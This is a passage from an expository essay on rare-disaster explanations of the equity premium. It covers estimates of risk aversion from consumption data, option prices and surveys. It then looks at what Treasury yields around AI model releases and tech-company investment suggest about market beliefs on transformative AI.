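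Barro and Jin varied the other inputs and found that γ changes little. It is 3.2 if p is 2.8 percent and 2.8 if p is 4.8 percent. It is 2.6 if the target premium is 3 percent instead of 5, and 3.2 if the premium is 7 percent. Raising the threshold to 14.5 percent leaves the consumption estimate at 3.00, although the GDP estimate rises from 2.75 to 3.41. The confidence interval is probably too narrow because most of the 22 large disasters come from the same few wars.

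Brzeziński replicated Barro and Jin's results in *Relative risk aversion and power-law distribution of macroeconomic disasters* (2013; published in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2015), using a more refined fitting method and a more comprehensive data set. Barro and Jin's estimates are therefore unlikely to be an accident of their fitting procedure, but the replication cannot show that the fitted curve holds for disasters worse than any on record.

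The exponent's value depends on how the source defines it. In the 2009 version of the paper, which has the same title, Barro and Jin (2009) wrote the density as A·z^(−α), without the added 1, and reported an α of 5.16. This describes the same tail as 4.16 in the new notation. Putting 5.16 into the newer formula would make severe disasters too rare, lowering the share of disasters above the cutoff that at least halve consumption from 21 percent to 15 percent.

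### The race between α and γ

Barro and Jin describe the premium as a race between the two parameters. Larger disasters are rarer, at a rate set by α, but they make a dollar more valuable, at a rate set by γ. With a single power law that starts at z₀, the average value of a dollar in a disaster is

E(z^γ) = z₀^γ × α/(α − γ).

With α at 4.16, the last fraction is 3.6 when γ is 3 and 26 when γ is 4. The fraction grows without limit as γ approaches α, and the premium is infinite if γ equals or exceeds α. The same is true of the two-part curve, with its upper exponent in place of α.

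Real premiums are finite, so Barro and Jin accept only pairs in which γ is smaller than α, and their two estimates have to be used as a pair. The low end of the interval for α, 2.66, goes with a γ below 2.66, and combining it with their central γ of 3 would give an infinite premium. A valuation that takes γ from one study and α from another can also imply an infinite premium without anyone noticing.

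The data may also miss disasters that would change the estimate of γ. If a second kind of disaster had a yearly chance of 0.01 percent and a much fatter tail, a sample of 5,000 country-years would have about a 60 percent chance of containing none. But the premium would be finite only if γ were below the exponent of that unseen tail, however low the exponent is. Barro and Jin conclude that their data cannot rule out such disasters, and that the γ needed to match the premium could in principle be close to zero.

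They suggest resolving this by dropping the assumption that government bills are safe. In the 25 wartime crises for which they had data, the median real return on bills was −6.2 percent a year, mostly because of inflation, compared with 1.4 percent in 33 peacetime crises. If bills lose nearly as much as stocks in the most extreme collapses, those collapses add little to the gap between stock and bill returns. The equity premium is therefore a poor guide to how much people fear a collapse that would destroy the government's ability to pay. An AI catastrophe that disabled the state could be such a collapse.

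### When the danger changes over time

With a constant p, the price-dividend ratio never changes, so stock prices move only as much as consumption does. In the data Barro and Ursua assembled, the standard deviation is 6.4 percent for annual consumption growth and 31.7 percent for stock returns. Company debt accounts for only part of the difference.

Xavier Gabaix (2012) and Jessica Wachter (2013) addressed this by letting the probability of disaster vary. Stocks can then crash because investors think a disaster has become more likely, even if none follows. As a rough guide, Barro's own formula for the price-dividend ratio implies that, with γ at 4 and θ at 0.5, a permanent and unexpected doubling of p from 1.7 to 3.4 percent lowers stock prices by about 15 percent without changing current consumption.

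Gabaix also lets the severity of disasters vary. Barro and Ursua report that his model can account for several other features of financial markets, such as the high price of options that pay only if the stock market collapses. It also explains why companies pay so much more than the government to borrow even though they seldom default, because their defaults cluster in the worst times, when investors most need the money.

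A changing p can also add to the premium. When γ is above θ and θ is below 1, as in Barro's calibration, investors dislike bad news about the future in itself, and their shares fall when it arrives. They want compensation for that risk too, so a lower γ may be enough to explain the premium. But nobody observes the probability investors have in mind from year to year. A modeller who is free to choose how it moves can explain a great deal, so these models need a separate measure of p to be convincing.

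François Gourio built a business-cycle model in which the probability of disaster changes over time. In his preferred version, a rise in that probability lowers investment and output before any disaster happens. By the same reasoning, growing fear of an AI-driven collapse could lower investment and output even if the collapse never came. Valuations that include only the losses from the disaster itself omit this effect.

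### Slow disasters and recoveries

Barro's formula does not account for how slowly most disasters unfold or for the partial recoveries that follow them. Both features raise the γ needed to explain the equity premium, as shown by the estimates that Barro and Ursua report from the model of crises and recoveries.

| Disasters in the model | γ needed for a premium of about 5% |
|---|---|
| Instantaneous and permanent | 3.0 |
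| Over several years and permanent | 4.4 |
| Over several years, with partial recovery | 6.4 |

Timing accounts for the first increase. The stock market crashes when investors learn that a disaster has begun, when consumption has fallen only a little. Shareholders take their losses before the point at which an extra dollar is worth most to them, so stocks are less dangerous to hold than the formula implies. Recoveries account for the second increase, because a temporary loss reduces the value of a long-lived asset less than a permanent loss does.

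Historical returns support the concern about timing. Barro and Ursua found that stock returns and consumption growth were far too weakly correlated during disasters to explain average stock returns if both had to fall in the same period. They could fit the evidence only by allowing the crash and the depression to come at different times, and they admitted that this approach needs a disciplined model to be convincing.

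The 6.4 figure has a 90 percent interval of 5.3 to 7.8, which does not overlap with Barro and Jin's interval for instantaneous disasters. If bills also lose part of their value in 40 percent of disasters, the required γ rises to 7.5. *Rare Events and Long-Run Risks* (Barro and Jin, 2020) combines disasters with slow changes in growth and volatility, using consumption data from 42 economies. The combined model required a γ of around 6, and disasters still explained most of the premium. In an earlier version, Barro and Jin (2016) reported that the model still substantially understated the volatility of stock returns, and they expected that allowing the disaster probability to change would help.

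A higher γ does not necessarily make removing the historical risk worth more, because the same model lets consumption recover, which makes disasters less harmful. Consumption might not recover after an AI-driven collapse that struck every large economy, while people's risk aversion would still be the 6.4 inferred from a history with recoveries. Avoiding such a collapse would then be worth more than either model implies for past disasters. But 6.4 is far above Barro and Jin's tail exponent of 4.16, so combining it with their size distribution gives an infinite expected loss. A valuation that uses the higher γ therefore needs a limit on the size of the collapse or a distribution with a thinner tail.

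### Estimates from outside the stock market

If γ describes how people value consumption in general, it should also affect other decisions, such as how much to work. When γ is high, the value of extra money falls quickly as people grow richer, so a rise in wages should lead them to work much less. Raj Chetty (2006) therefore used the response of working hours to wages to limit how high γ can be. According to Barro, Chetty concluded that the evidence on labour supply implies a γ below 2. Explaining behaviour in asset and insurance markets requires higher values, and Chetty inferred that the standard theory, in which one utility function governs all these decisions, must be abandoned.

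Barro agreed with that inference but argued that the limit does not apply to his own model. Besides γ and θ, his model has a third parameter for trading consumption against leisure. Working hours depend on that parameter, so they provide no information about γ. The argument is consistent, but it removes one of the few checks on γ that do not rely on financial markets, so γ must be inferred from the premium it is mainly used to explain.

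Estimates of risk aversion are around 10 in the rival theory of long-run risks, which attributes the premium to slow changes in growth rather than sudden collapses. The next table shows what these values imply for two choices. The first is a coin toss that permanently either doubles or cuts a person's consumption. The second is a payment in one year to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing half of that year's consumption.

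| Evidence | γ | Largest cut a person would risk for an even chance of doubling | Share of the year's consumption worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour supply (upper limit) | 2 | 33% | 0.10% |
| Fitted curve, Barro and Jin | 3 | 24% | 0.15% |
| Recorded disaster sizes | 3.5 | 21% | 0.19% |
| Disasters with recoveries | 6.4 | 12% | 0.75% |
| Long-run risks | 10 | 7% | 4.5% |

The expected loss in the second choice is 0.05 percent. Barro and Ursua consider a γ of 6 implausibly high and look for additions to the model that would lower it. Their objection is not decisive, because in the coin toss someone with a γ of 6.4 would refuse to risk a permanent 15 percent cut in living standards for an even chance of doubling them, which seems cautious but not absurd. Values of 3 and 6.4 are both defensible, and the payment is five times as large at 6.4 as at 3.

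## Tests of the calibration from options, surveys and statistics

Because economists choose γ so that disasters account for the equity premium, the fit is not evidence that fear of disasters causes the premium. Testing this claim requires evidence not used in the calibration. The most direct evidence comes from stock options, which investors use to insure themselves against a crash.

### The price of insurance against a crash

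A put option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a price fixed in advance, called the strike. Suppose a stock index stands at 100 and a three-month put on it has a strike of 70. The put pays 20 if the index ends at 50 and nothing if it ends at 70 or above. Ordinary fluctuations almost never lower a large index by 30 percent in three months, so the buyer is paying almost entirely for protection against a crash. Such puts have a price every day, even in decades without a crash.

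Inferring the true probability of a crash from that price requires a value for γ. The put pays out when an extra dollar is worth more than usual, so investors will pay more than its expected payout. In a model by the economist Gerrit Meyerheim, summarized in 190researchblog's *The Market Prices Disasters as 1‑in‑8*, investors price a major disaster as if its chance were 13 percent a year, about eight times the historical 1.7 percent.

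Backus, Chernov and Martin (2011) made this conversion in *Disasters Implied by Equity Index Options* and compared the result with the historical record. To represent that record, they assumed a disaster probability of 1 percent a year and a typical fall in consumption of 26 percent, and found that a γ of 5.38 matches the equity premium. In their model, investors with that γ would price options as if disasters had a 7 percent chance each year and a typical size of 34 percent, but actual option prices imply much milder disasters.

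| | Based on consumption disasters | Based on option prices |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden drops per year | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| Typical fall in consumption in each | 26% | 0.6% |
| Yearly chance that growth is at least 10.5 points below average | 0.90% | 0.86% |
| Yearly chance that growth is at least 17.5 points below average | 0.79% | 0.02% |
| γ needed | 5.38 | 10.07 |

The two columns give similar chances of a bad year, but their chances of a very bad one differ by a factor of about forty. With milder crashes, people must be more risk-averse for stocks to earn the same premium, so γ nearly doubles, from 5.38 to 10.07. To remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing half of a year's consumption, a person would give up 0.45 percent of that consumption at the lower γ and 4.6 percent at the higher one.

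Backus and colleagues assumed that the risk of a crash never changes and that stock returns move in a fixed relation to consumption. The options they plot have strikes within about 6 percent of the market price, so their estimate for severe crashes is extrapolated from small ones. They also found that option prices imply much larger swings in the value of an extra dollar than the equity premium does. A model can therefore match the premium and still fail to account for most of what investors pay for insurance.

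Barro and Liao (2019), in *Tractable Rare Disaster Probability and Options-Pricing*, a paper published in 2021, used puts much further from the market price. Their main data are a large dealer's month-end quotes for seven stock indices, with strikes from 50 to 90 percent of the index and maturities from 30 to 180 days. The American data run from August 1994 to June 2018. If disaster sizes follow a power law and stocks fall in proportion to consumption, then

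price of the put / index = [α·z₀^α / ((α − γ)(1 + α − γ))] × p × T × ε^(1 + α − γ),

where T is the maturity in years, ε is the strike as a fraction of the index, and z₀ is the smallest disaster, set at 1.1. With γ at 3, the pooled estimates for the seven indices are an α of 6.55 and an average p of 6.1 percent. The three-month put with a strike of 70 then costs

0.757 × 0.061 × 0.25 × 0.197 = 0.0023,

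or 23 cents when the index is at 100 dollars. The average payout is under 3 cents, so buyers pay about nine times what they can expect to get back. Sellers make money almost every year and suffer enormous losses in a disaster.

The formula passes one demanding test. It implies that the price of a put rises in proportion to its maturity, because a crash is twice as likely in six months as in three. In the standard model without crashes, the price of a put with a strike at the market price rises with the square root of maturity. Barro and Liao estimated an exponent on maturity of 0.99 for the United States, almost exactly the 1 that their formula implies, and 0.50 for puts with a strike at the market price.

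The formula does less well on the severity of crashes. How fast put prices fall as the strike gets lower gives an estimate of α − γ. From puts with strikes of 50 to 70 percent, which pay only in a severe crash, Barro and Liao estimate α − γ at 3.2 to 3.5. They compared their results with the single power law, whose exponent α of about 6.3 fits the largest historical disasters badly. Using the exponent that fits large disasters better, 4.16, gives a γ of 1 or less, which is far too low to explain the premium. Investors seem to fear extreme crashes less than the fitted curve behind a γ of 3 implies. This evidence isn't decisive, because the confidence interval for the 4.16 estimate extends to 6.14, which would allow a γ of nearly 3.

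### Probabilities inferred from options

Barro and Liao's average disaster probability for the United States, 6.2 percent a year, is well above the 3 to 4 percent in the historical record. The difference may come from the γ they assumed. With the same option data, their formula gives a pooled p of 4.8 percent at a γ of 4 and 2.9 percent at 6.4. Option prices, much like the equity premium, thus cannot separate γ from p. A γ of about 5 would reproduce the historical frequency, but only with an α of about 8.6, which makes large disasters rarer than they have been.

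The estimated probability also varies widely over time. For the United States, it reached 29 percent a year in August 1998, during the Russian debt crisis, and 42 percent in late 2008. Estimates for different countries move closely together, with an average correlation of 0.89, which fits the idea that investors mostly fear a shared, global disaster. The United States had no disaster during the sample period, an outcome that had a 22 percent chance of occurring at the estimated probabilities.

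The stock market crash of October 1987 is harder to reconcile with this interpretation. The S&P 500 index fell 20.5 percent in one day without causing a consumption disaster, but the estimated yearly probability rose from an average of 0.4 percent in the four years before the crash to 2.9 percent from late 1988 to mid-1994 and 7.0 percent after that. Investors may have learned in 1987 that the world was more dangerous than they had thought, or the higher put prices could reflect fear of similar crashes, since a put pays whenever stocks crash, whether or not consumption falls. Barro and Liao acknowledge that their series could also reflect changes in risk aversion. In support of their interpretation, they found that a rise of one percentage point in the estimated probability is associated with GDP growth about 0.2 points lower in the worst tenth of outcomes over the next year, and with little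 change in the best tenth.

Seo and Wachter (2013) argue that the historical disasters and option prices are compatible if the risk of disaster varies over time. Investors then keep reassessing that risk, so stocks fluctuate considerably even in normal times. This raises option prices, especially at strikes near the market price. If the risk is constant, as in the model of Backus and colleagues, those prices have to be explained by frequent small crashes. Barro and Liao's results support Seo and Wachter's explanation. They estimate that the chance of a jump in p during the option's life accounts for more than two fifths of the average price of a put with a strike of 90 percent, but almost none of the price at 50 percent.

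Other market data also suggest that investors worry little about extreme losses. Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang inferred from financial markets a 57 percent chance that a sudden shock would destroy at least 15 percent of capital within fifty years. Overcoming Bias' *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe* extends their formula to larger shocks and calculates a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of losing more than half of all capital over two centuries. Five of the 99 disasters in Barro and Jin's data at least halved consumption. If such falls continued at their historical rate, a country would have about a one-in-three chance of one over the same period. The first estimate covers sudden losses of capital and the second covers falls in consumption that took years, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap.

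### Forecasters' probabilities of a slump

Surveys provide probabilities that do not depend on γ. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, economists estimate each quarter the probability that American GDP growth will fall within various ranges. Naebi (2026, *Finance Research Letters*) used the probability they gave to the worst outcomes as investors' belief about disaster risk in the models of Barro, Gourio and Gabaix. The resulting premium rises in crises but averages only about 3.3 percent, roughly half the historical American average. All three models give similar results.

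Naebi describes this as a conservative upper-bound test. For most of the survey's history, its lowest category has covered any fall in GDP of more than 2 or 3 percent, which includes ordinary recessions. Counting all of these falls as disasters should overstate the premium, but the resulting premium is still too low.

The shortfall is smaller if the 3.3 percent applies to businesses without debt, as Barro's formula does. The model then explains at least two thirds of the premium it has to match, which is 4.3 to 5 percent. Also, the forecasters are not the investors who set stock prices, and they may give little thought to a war or a collapse they have never seen. Still, the survey provides no evidence that well-informed people expect disasters to be more frequent than the historical record suggests.

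### Disasters that unfold over years

Ghosh and Julliard (2012), in *Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, answer the question in their title with "Probably not." They began by asking whether an unusually lucky sample could be hiding the true risk. If investors price stocks correctly, the extra return of stocks over bills in each year t, R(t), should satisfy

Σ w(t) × [C(t)/C(t−1)]^(−γ) × R(t) = 0,

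where w(t) is the probability of a year like t. The usual method gives every year in the sample the same weight. Ghosh and Julliard let the weights vary, so that a year like 1931 could count for more than its share, while keeping them as close to equal as the equation allows.

Even with this freedom, the estimate of γ from American data for 1929 to 2009 was 28.5, with only a 1.7 percent probability that γ is 10 or less. Most estimates for Britain and seven other rich countries were also far above 10. Because reweighting cannot add a disaster that is missing from the sample, Ghosh and Julliard also replaced the American Great Depression with each of 58 disasters from other countries in turn, and the estimate of γ never fell below 10.

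These estimates are much higher than Barro's because Ghosh and Julliard spread each disaster over the years it lasted. Suppose γ is 4 and consumption falls by 40 percent. If the whole fall happens in one year, an extra dollar becomes 7.7 times as valuable as it was the year before. If it takes four years, consumption falls by 12 percent a year, and an extra dollar becomes only 1.7 times as valuable each year. A crash in any one of those years then hurts shareholders much less.

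| Treatment of disasters | Chance that one begins, per year | γ needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fall in one year | 1.7% | about 4 |
| Spread over actual length | 1.7% | mid-twenties |
| Spread over actual length | 9.6% | 10 |
| Spread over actual length | 15.1% | 4 |

Spreading out the disasters matters this much only under power utility, in which shareholders compare this year's consumption with last year's and give no extra weight to news about later years. Under the more general preferences that separate γ from θ, shareholders fear the first bad year partly because it signals that more will follow. The model of Nakamura and colleagues combines slow disasters with such preferences, and its γ of 4.4 to 6.4 is far below 25. The timing of disasters is therefore a good reason to doubt a γ of 3, but not to believe one of 25.

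Ghosh and Julliard also calculated how unlikely the historical record would be if disasters explained the premium. They fixed γ at 10, found how probable each kind of year would have to be to eliminate the puzzle, and used those probabilities to simulate 10,000 histories as long as the American sample. Only about 2 percent of these had an unexplained premium as large as the actual one, 5.9 percentage points, so if the explanation is right, the United States was very lucky.

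This objection is stronger against Rietz's account than against Barro's. The simulated histories have a median premium of only 2.7 percent, so the rest has to come from luck. Barro's formula gives a high premium even when disasters occur as often as expected. Barro and Ursua report that stocks beat bills by 7.1 percentage points a year across many countries, in data that include both world wars. If the premium is that high even where disasters occurred, it does not depend on the United States having been lucky enough to avoid them.

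Consumption risk explained 79 percent of the differences in average return among ten portfolios of stocks sorted by past performance, but almost none of them once Ghosh and Julliard gave bad years more weight. Nearly all stocks fall together in a general collapse, so fear of a collapse cannot easily explain why some stocks earn more than others.

### Premiums in wars and financial crises

If fear of lost consumption drives the premium, the premium should be highest when consumption is most at risk. Tyler Muir (2017), in *Financial Crises and Risk Premia*, tested this with data from 14 countries over more than 140 years. He found that stock prices fell in financial crises, recessions and wars. In financial crises they fell by much more than later profits justified, which means investors were demanding a higher return. He found no comparable rise in the return investors demanded in recessions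 or wars, although consumption fell most in wars.

Muir's results suggest that the health of banks and other financial firms matters in its own right. When these firms lose much of their capital, they cannot hold as many risky assets, so prices must fall until other investors buy them. A defender of disaster models can answer that the premium depends on the disasters people still expect, and that the worst may seem to be over once a war is under way. That is possible, but the theory is then hard to test without a separate measure of what people expected.

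The result also matters for γ, because Barro and Ursúa's estimate rises from 3.5 to about 9 when they leave out the wars. Muir studied how the premium changes over time, not its average level, so he does not show that investors ignore the risk of war. But his result does cast doubt on including the wars, which contribute most to the lower estimate.

### Parameters the data cannot check

All these tests face the same statistical difficulty. Martin, in *Consumption-Based Asset Pricing with Higher Cumulants* (2013), calls the importance of disasters "a double-edged sword", because their frequency and size have a large effect on asset prices but are extremely hard to estimate. If one of the 60 disasters in Barro's data had been a 70 percent fall instead of an average one, the equity premium in his formula, with γ at 4, would rise from 5.9 to 8.3 percent. But even if such a fall truly happened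 about once in 3,500 country-years, roughly the amount of data he had, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that his data contained no example.

Martin's solution is to work from observable asset prices without specifying the disasters behind them. This can help value the combined risk that markets price, but it cannot isolate the share that comes from AI because no asset price reflects that risk alone.

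In *Measuring "Dark Matter" in Asset Pricing Models* (2024), Hui Chen, Winston Dou and Leonid Kogan developed a measure of this kind of dependence. They compare the precision of two estimates of a model's parameters, one from economic data alone and one that also requires the model to match asset prices. If the second estimate is much more precise, the model relies on features that the economic data can barely check. For example, the three world disasters since 1890 are compatible with a yearly chance of disaster from 0.5 to 7.5 percent. Once γ and the disaster sizes are fixed, requiring the right equity premium shrinks that range almost to a single number, but the reliability of that number depends on the assumption that disasters cause the premium. Chen, Dou and Kogan show that a model with a large amount of this "dark matter" is hard to refute with the data used to build it and tends to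 fit new data poorly.

### Rival explanations

They also applied their measure to the main competing theory, long-run risk. Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron proposed in 2004 that growth has a small, slowly changing component. A slight decline in expected growth that lasts for decades eventually makes people much poorer, so investors dislike stocks that fall on such news. The theory requires people to be highly risk-averse and fairly willing to shift consumption between years. According to Ghosh and Julliard, later work by Bansal, Dana Kiku and Yaron found that large disasters followed by recovery add almost nothing to the premium in this framework, while tiny but persistent drops in growth can add a lot.

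Defenders of the disaster explanation can point out that nobody directly observes those slow changes, while historians have documented the economic collapses of Germany and Japan. When Barro and Jin put both kinds of risk into one model, disasters explained most of the equity premium.

In 1999 John Campbell and John Cochrane explained the premium through habit. In their model, utility depends on how far consumption C exceeds a habit level X, which slowly follows past consumption. Risk aversion is then a fixed parameter divided by (C − X)/C. They set the parameter at 2, and the gap C − X is normally about 6 percent of consumption, so people behave as if γ were about 35. In a recession the gap narrows and people become more cautious still, so stocks must offer a higher return.

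No single γ can represent how habit would change the value of avoiding a collapse. A sudden fall in consumption would be extremely painful because it would bring people close to the level they are used to, but they would gradually adjust if the loss lasted. A valuation based on habit would therefore give more weight to the speed of an AI-driven collapse and less to its duration. Meyerheim's theory combines modest ordinary risk aversion with a separate aversion to extreme losses, which would matter for rare catastrophes but hardly at all for everyday gambles.

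### If disasters explain only part of the premium

If the historical disaster sizes are right but something else, such as taxes or the convenience of holding government bills, accounts for part of the premium, the implied γ is lower. The next table applies the premium formula to Barro and Jin's fitted curve, which yields a γ of 3 when disasters must explain the full 5 percent. The payment is again the share of one year's consumption worth giving up to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing half of it.

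| Part of the 5 percent premium that disasters explain | γ | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.0 | 0.15% |
| Half | 2.45 | 0.12% |
| A quarter | 1.8 | 0.09% |

Halving the contribution of disasters to the premium lowers the payment by only about a fifth, because a small reduction in γ removes much of the premium. The drop is somewhat larger with Barro's recorded disaster sizes. The γ needed to explain a debt-adjusted premium of 4.3 percent is about 3.6. It falls to about 2.8 if disasters explain only half of that premium, which lowers the payment from 0.19 to 0.14 percent.

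The adjustment goes the other way if investors expect milder or less frequent disasters than the calibration assumes but the premium is still entirely a reward for bearing that risk. To double Naebi's 3.3 percent premium, for instance, γ would have to rise by about 0.8. With crashes as small as those Backus and colleagues infer, γ would have to be about 10, and the payment would be 4.6 percent, nearly forty times the payment when γ is 2.45. That figure is less reliable for a large collapse, because it is extrapolated from people's apparent dislike of drops in consumption of less than 1 percent to a loss of half.

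## What financial markets and investment data say about AI

Economists cannot use past wars and depressions to estimate q, the added yearly chance of an AI-driven collapse, or how large such a collapse might be. Investors have good reason to think about both, so economists have looked for signs of their beliefs in market data. The evidence is indirect and comes from how the prices of ordinary assets move when news about AI arrives and from how much AI companies invest.

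### How AI outcomes would move bond yields

Government bonds are a natural place to look because their payments do not depend directly on the profits of AI companies. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until the government repays it, so yields fall when bond prices rise. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a paper they last revised in July 2026, start from the standard price of a safe bond that pays one unit of consumption in h years:

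price = E[β^h × u′(C(t+h)) / u′(C(t)) × S].

Here β is the weight people put on next year relative to this one, and u′(C) is the value of an extra dollar when consumption is C. S is 1 if money still matters at that date and 0 otherwise. People who expect to be richer value an extra future dollar less, so they pay less for the bond and its yield rises.

S is zero after human extinction, because nobody is left to spend the money. It is also zero in an economy so productive that everyone has all they could want, because more money adds nothing. Andrews and Farboodi call these outcomes "doom" and "bliss", and show that they have identical effects on asset prices in this model, so bond prices cannot show which of the two an investor expects.

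Fear of a survivable collapse instead lowers the yield, as in Rietz's model, because the bond still pays. Under power utility, a small increase in the yearly chance of an outcome changes the safe interest rate by that increase times (1 − the value of an extra dollar afterwards). The table applies this formula to an increase of 0.1 percentage points, with γ = 4.

| Outcome | Value of an extra dollar afterwards, relative to normal | Change in the safe real interest rate, in percentage points |
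|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | +0.10 |
| Extreme abundance | 0 | +0.10 |
| Consumption doubles | 0.06 | +0.09 |
| Consumption falls by a quarter | 3.2 | −0.22 |
| Consumption halves | 16 | −1.5 |

These figures assume that the government always pays its debts in full. If γ and θ are separate parameters and θ is between 0.5 and 1, the effects of the two collapses are roughly a quarter to a half as large, and the chance of a doubling barely changes the rate.

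### Treasury yields around 30 model releases

Andrews and Farboodi collected 30 release dates of flagship models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Sixteen of the dates were in 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds (Treasuries) fell around the releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries also fell.

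The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. News may have leaked, since outsiders often see a model early. For example, METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

Thirty events are a small sample, and many other things moved bond markets in those years. One test therefore assigns the releases to random dates within the same calendar year, repeats this 5,000 times, and counts how often yields move as much as they did around the real dates. Another keeps the real dates but shifts the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This second test allows for the possibility that laboratories time their releases in response to one another, but it leaves out every release after 7 July 2025 because it needs enough later data.

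They also used the forecasting site Metaculus to judge what kind of news each release contained. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier near the time of 17 releases and later near the time of 13. In a third test, they checked whether yields fell more when the forecast moved earlier by a larger amount. The table gives the probability of results at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

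| Test | Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | All | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Shifted yields | All | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Random dates | Forecast moved closer | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| Shifted yields | Forecast moved closer | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Random dates | Forecast moved away | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Shifted yields | Forecast moved away | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correlation with size of forecast change | All | 0.003 | 0.44 |

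The evidence is fairly strong for releases that brought the forecast closer and for the shorter window. In the longer window, which Andrews and Farboodi prefer for most of their analysis, the result for all releases is not statistically significant after the correction. Silicon Valley Bank failed four days before the release of GPT-4 and Claude 1, but dropping any single date barely changes the estimates. The decline at long maturities also remains significant after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

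Yields did not rise when the forecast moved later, although one might expect them to if good and bad news had opposite effects, possibly because even these releases were good news by another measure. The Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

The findings have changed across versions of the paper. The first, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), covered 15 releases in 2023 and 2024 by five laboratories, including DeepSeek. It estimated that the average release lowered the yearly chance of extinction or extreme abundance by 0.132 percentage points, if growth expectations did not change. The estimate rose to 0.208 in the September 2025 version and fell to 0.098 in the latest. The first version suggested that recent releases might have made investors pessimistic about AI's effect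 on growth. The latest concludes that the data are not enough to distinguish this explanation from several more optimistic ones.

### Competing explanations for the fall

If lower growth expectations are the whole explanation, the average release cut expected yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points with γ at 2, or 1.47 points over 30 releases. American consumption grew by only 1.8 percent a year in the century that Mehra and Prescott studied, so investors would have stopped expecting most of their future consumption growth during an AI boom. If a lower chance of extinction or abundance is the whole explanation, that yearly chance fell by a total of 2.93 points. Unless other news kept raising it, investors in 2022 must have put it at nearly 3 percent a year or more. Neither result is easy to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible.

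Comparing ordinary and inflation-protected Treasuries can rule out the second explanation as the only cause. Two such bonds that pay on the same date are equally worthless after extinction or extreme abundance, so a change in the chance of either outcome should move both prices in the same proportion. Around the releases, however, ordinary bonds maturing in nine years or more rose in price relative to protected ones, which also suggests that investors expected less inflation in the long run.

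A greater fear of survivable collapse would require a much smaller change in beliefs. With γ at 4 and power utility, yields fall by 0.1 percentage points if the yearly chance of a halving rises by 1 in 15,000. Andrews and Farboodi found that uncertainty about growth played little part, but their test does not exclude this possibility. The test relies on interest rates changing more at distant horizons than at near ones, because uncertainty about the growth rate compounds over time. A constant yearly chance of collapse would lower rates equally at every horizon, which would appear as slower growth in their model. Stock prices would not reveal the fear either, because by Barro's formula a change this small would lower them by only about 0.2 percent. The fall in yields is therefore compatible with a fear of collapse, but the data provide no specific evidence of it.

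Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that yields can fall even when AI news is good for growth. Tax revenue grows with the economy, but much government spending does not. By Congressional Budget Office rules of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue and saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth has the opposite effect and makes government debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent, and lower yields by about 0.7 points, though a later passage puts the fall at 1.01 points. Using the smaller figure, the 0.09-point decline they measured over 15 days would require only about 0.013 points of extra growth a year.

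The windfall might not last. Congress cut taxes in 2001 and 2003, soon after the surpluses of the late 1990s. The price of insurance against an American default is also some evidence against the fiscal explanation, because it showed no clear pattern around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. This insurance does not cover losses from inflation, so ordinary Treasuries could still have become safer if investors expected lower inflation. But lower expected inflation would not explain why yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too.

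If Kung and colleagues are right, fear of an AI-driven collapse might raise Treasury yields. A collapse would cut tax revenue far more than spending, so bondholders would expect losses when they could least afford them. Lustig (2026) argues in *America's Risky Debt* that investors already pay less than they used to for the safety of Treasuries. The negative signs in the table of bond yields hold only for debt that investors trust to survive the collapse.

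Other explanations depend on who gains from AI. In a model by Caleb Maresca, AI raises total growth but shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets. People who hold safe bonds expect to consume less, so they save more and push yields down. Ricardo Caballero argues that the gains go to wealthy households, which save much of them. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields fell around releases of models whose weights companies keep private but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This may fit such explanations, since open models might spread the gains more widely, but other readings are possible.

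The overall level of yields is even harder to interpret, because AI companies are also borrowing heavily. Wall Street estimates collected by the Dallas Fed (2026) centre on $300 billion of AI-related investment-grade bonds for 2026. According to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), 30-year Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2007 in May 2026, and analysts attributed this partly to AI investment, along with inflation and changing expectations of the Federal Reserve. A rise in yields with these causes is not evidence that investors expect AI to bring extinction or abundance.

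### A disaster model turned upside down

Corporate investment offers another way to infer beliefs about AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on capital equipment and buildings in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and are forecast to spend $755 billion in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask how much more productive AI must have become for this spending to break even.

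One model of an AI boom adapts a model of rare disasters. In Gourio's version, a disaster destroys capital and productivity in the same proportion, so firms have no reason to change how much they invest. In the AI version, a sudden boom raises the AI sector's productivity but not its capital, so firms have too few data centres and rush to build more. The ideal amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity, so the size of the rush shows how big a boom managers believe has happened.

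They assumed that AI capital loses a quarter of its value each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what had worn out. The initial stock was therefore 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion. Actual and projected spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion. If firms expand at once and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years, the boom factor is

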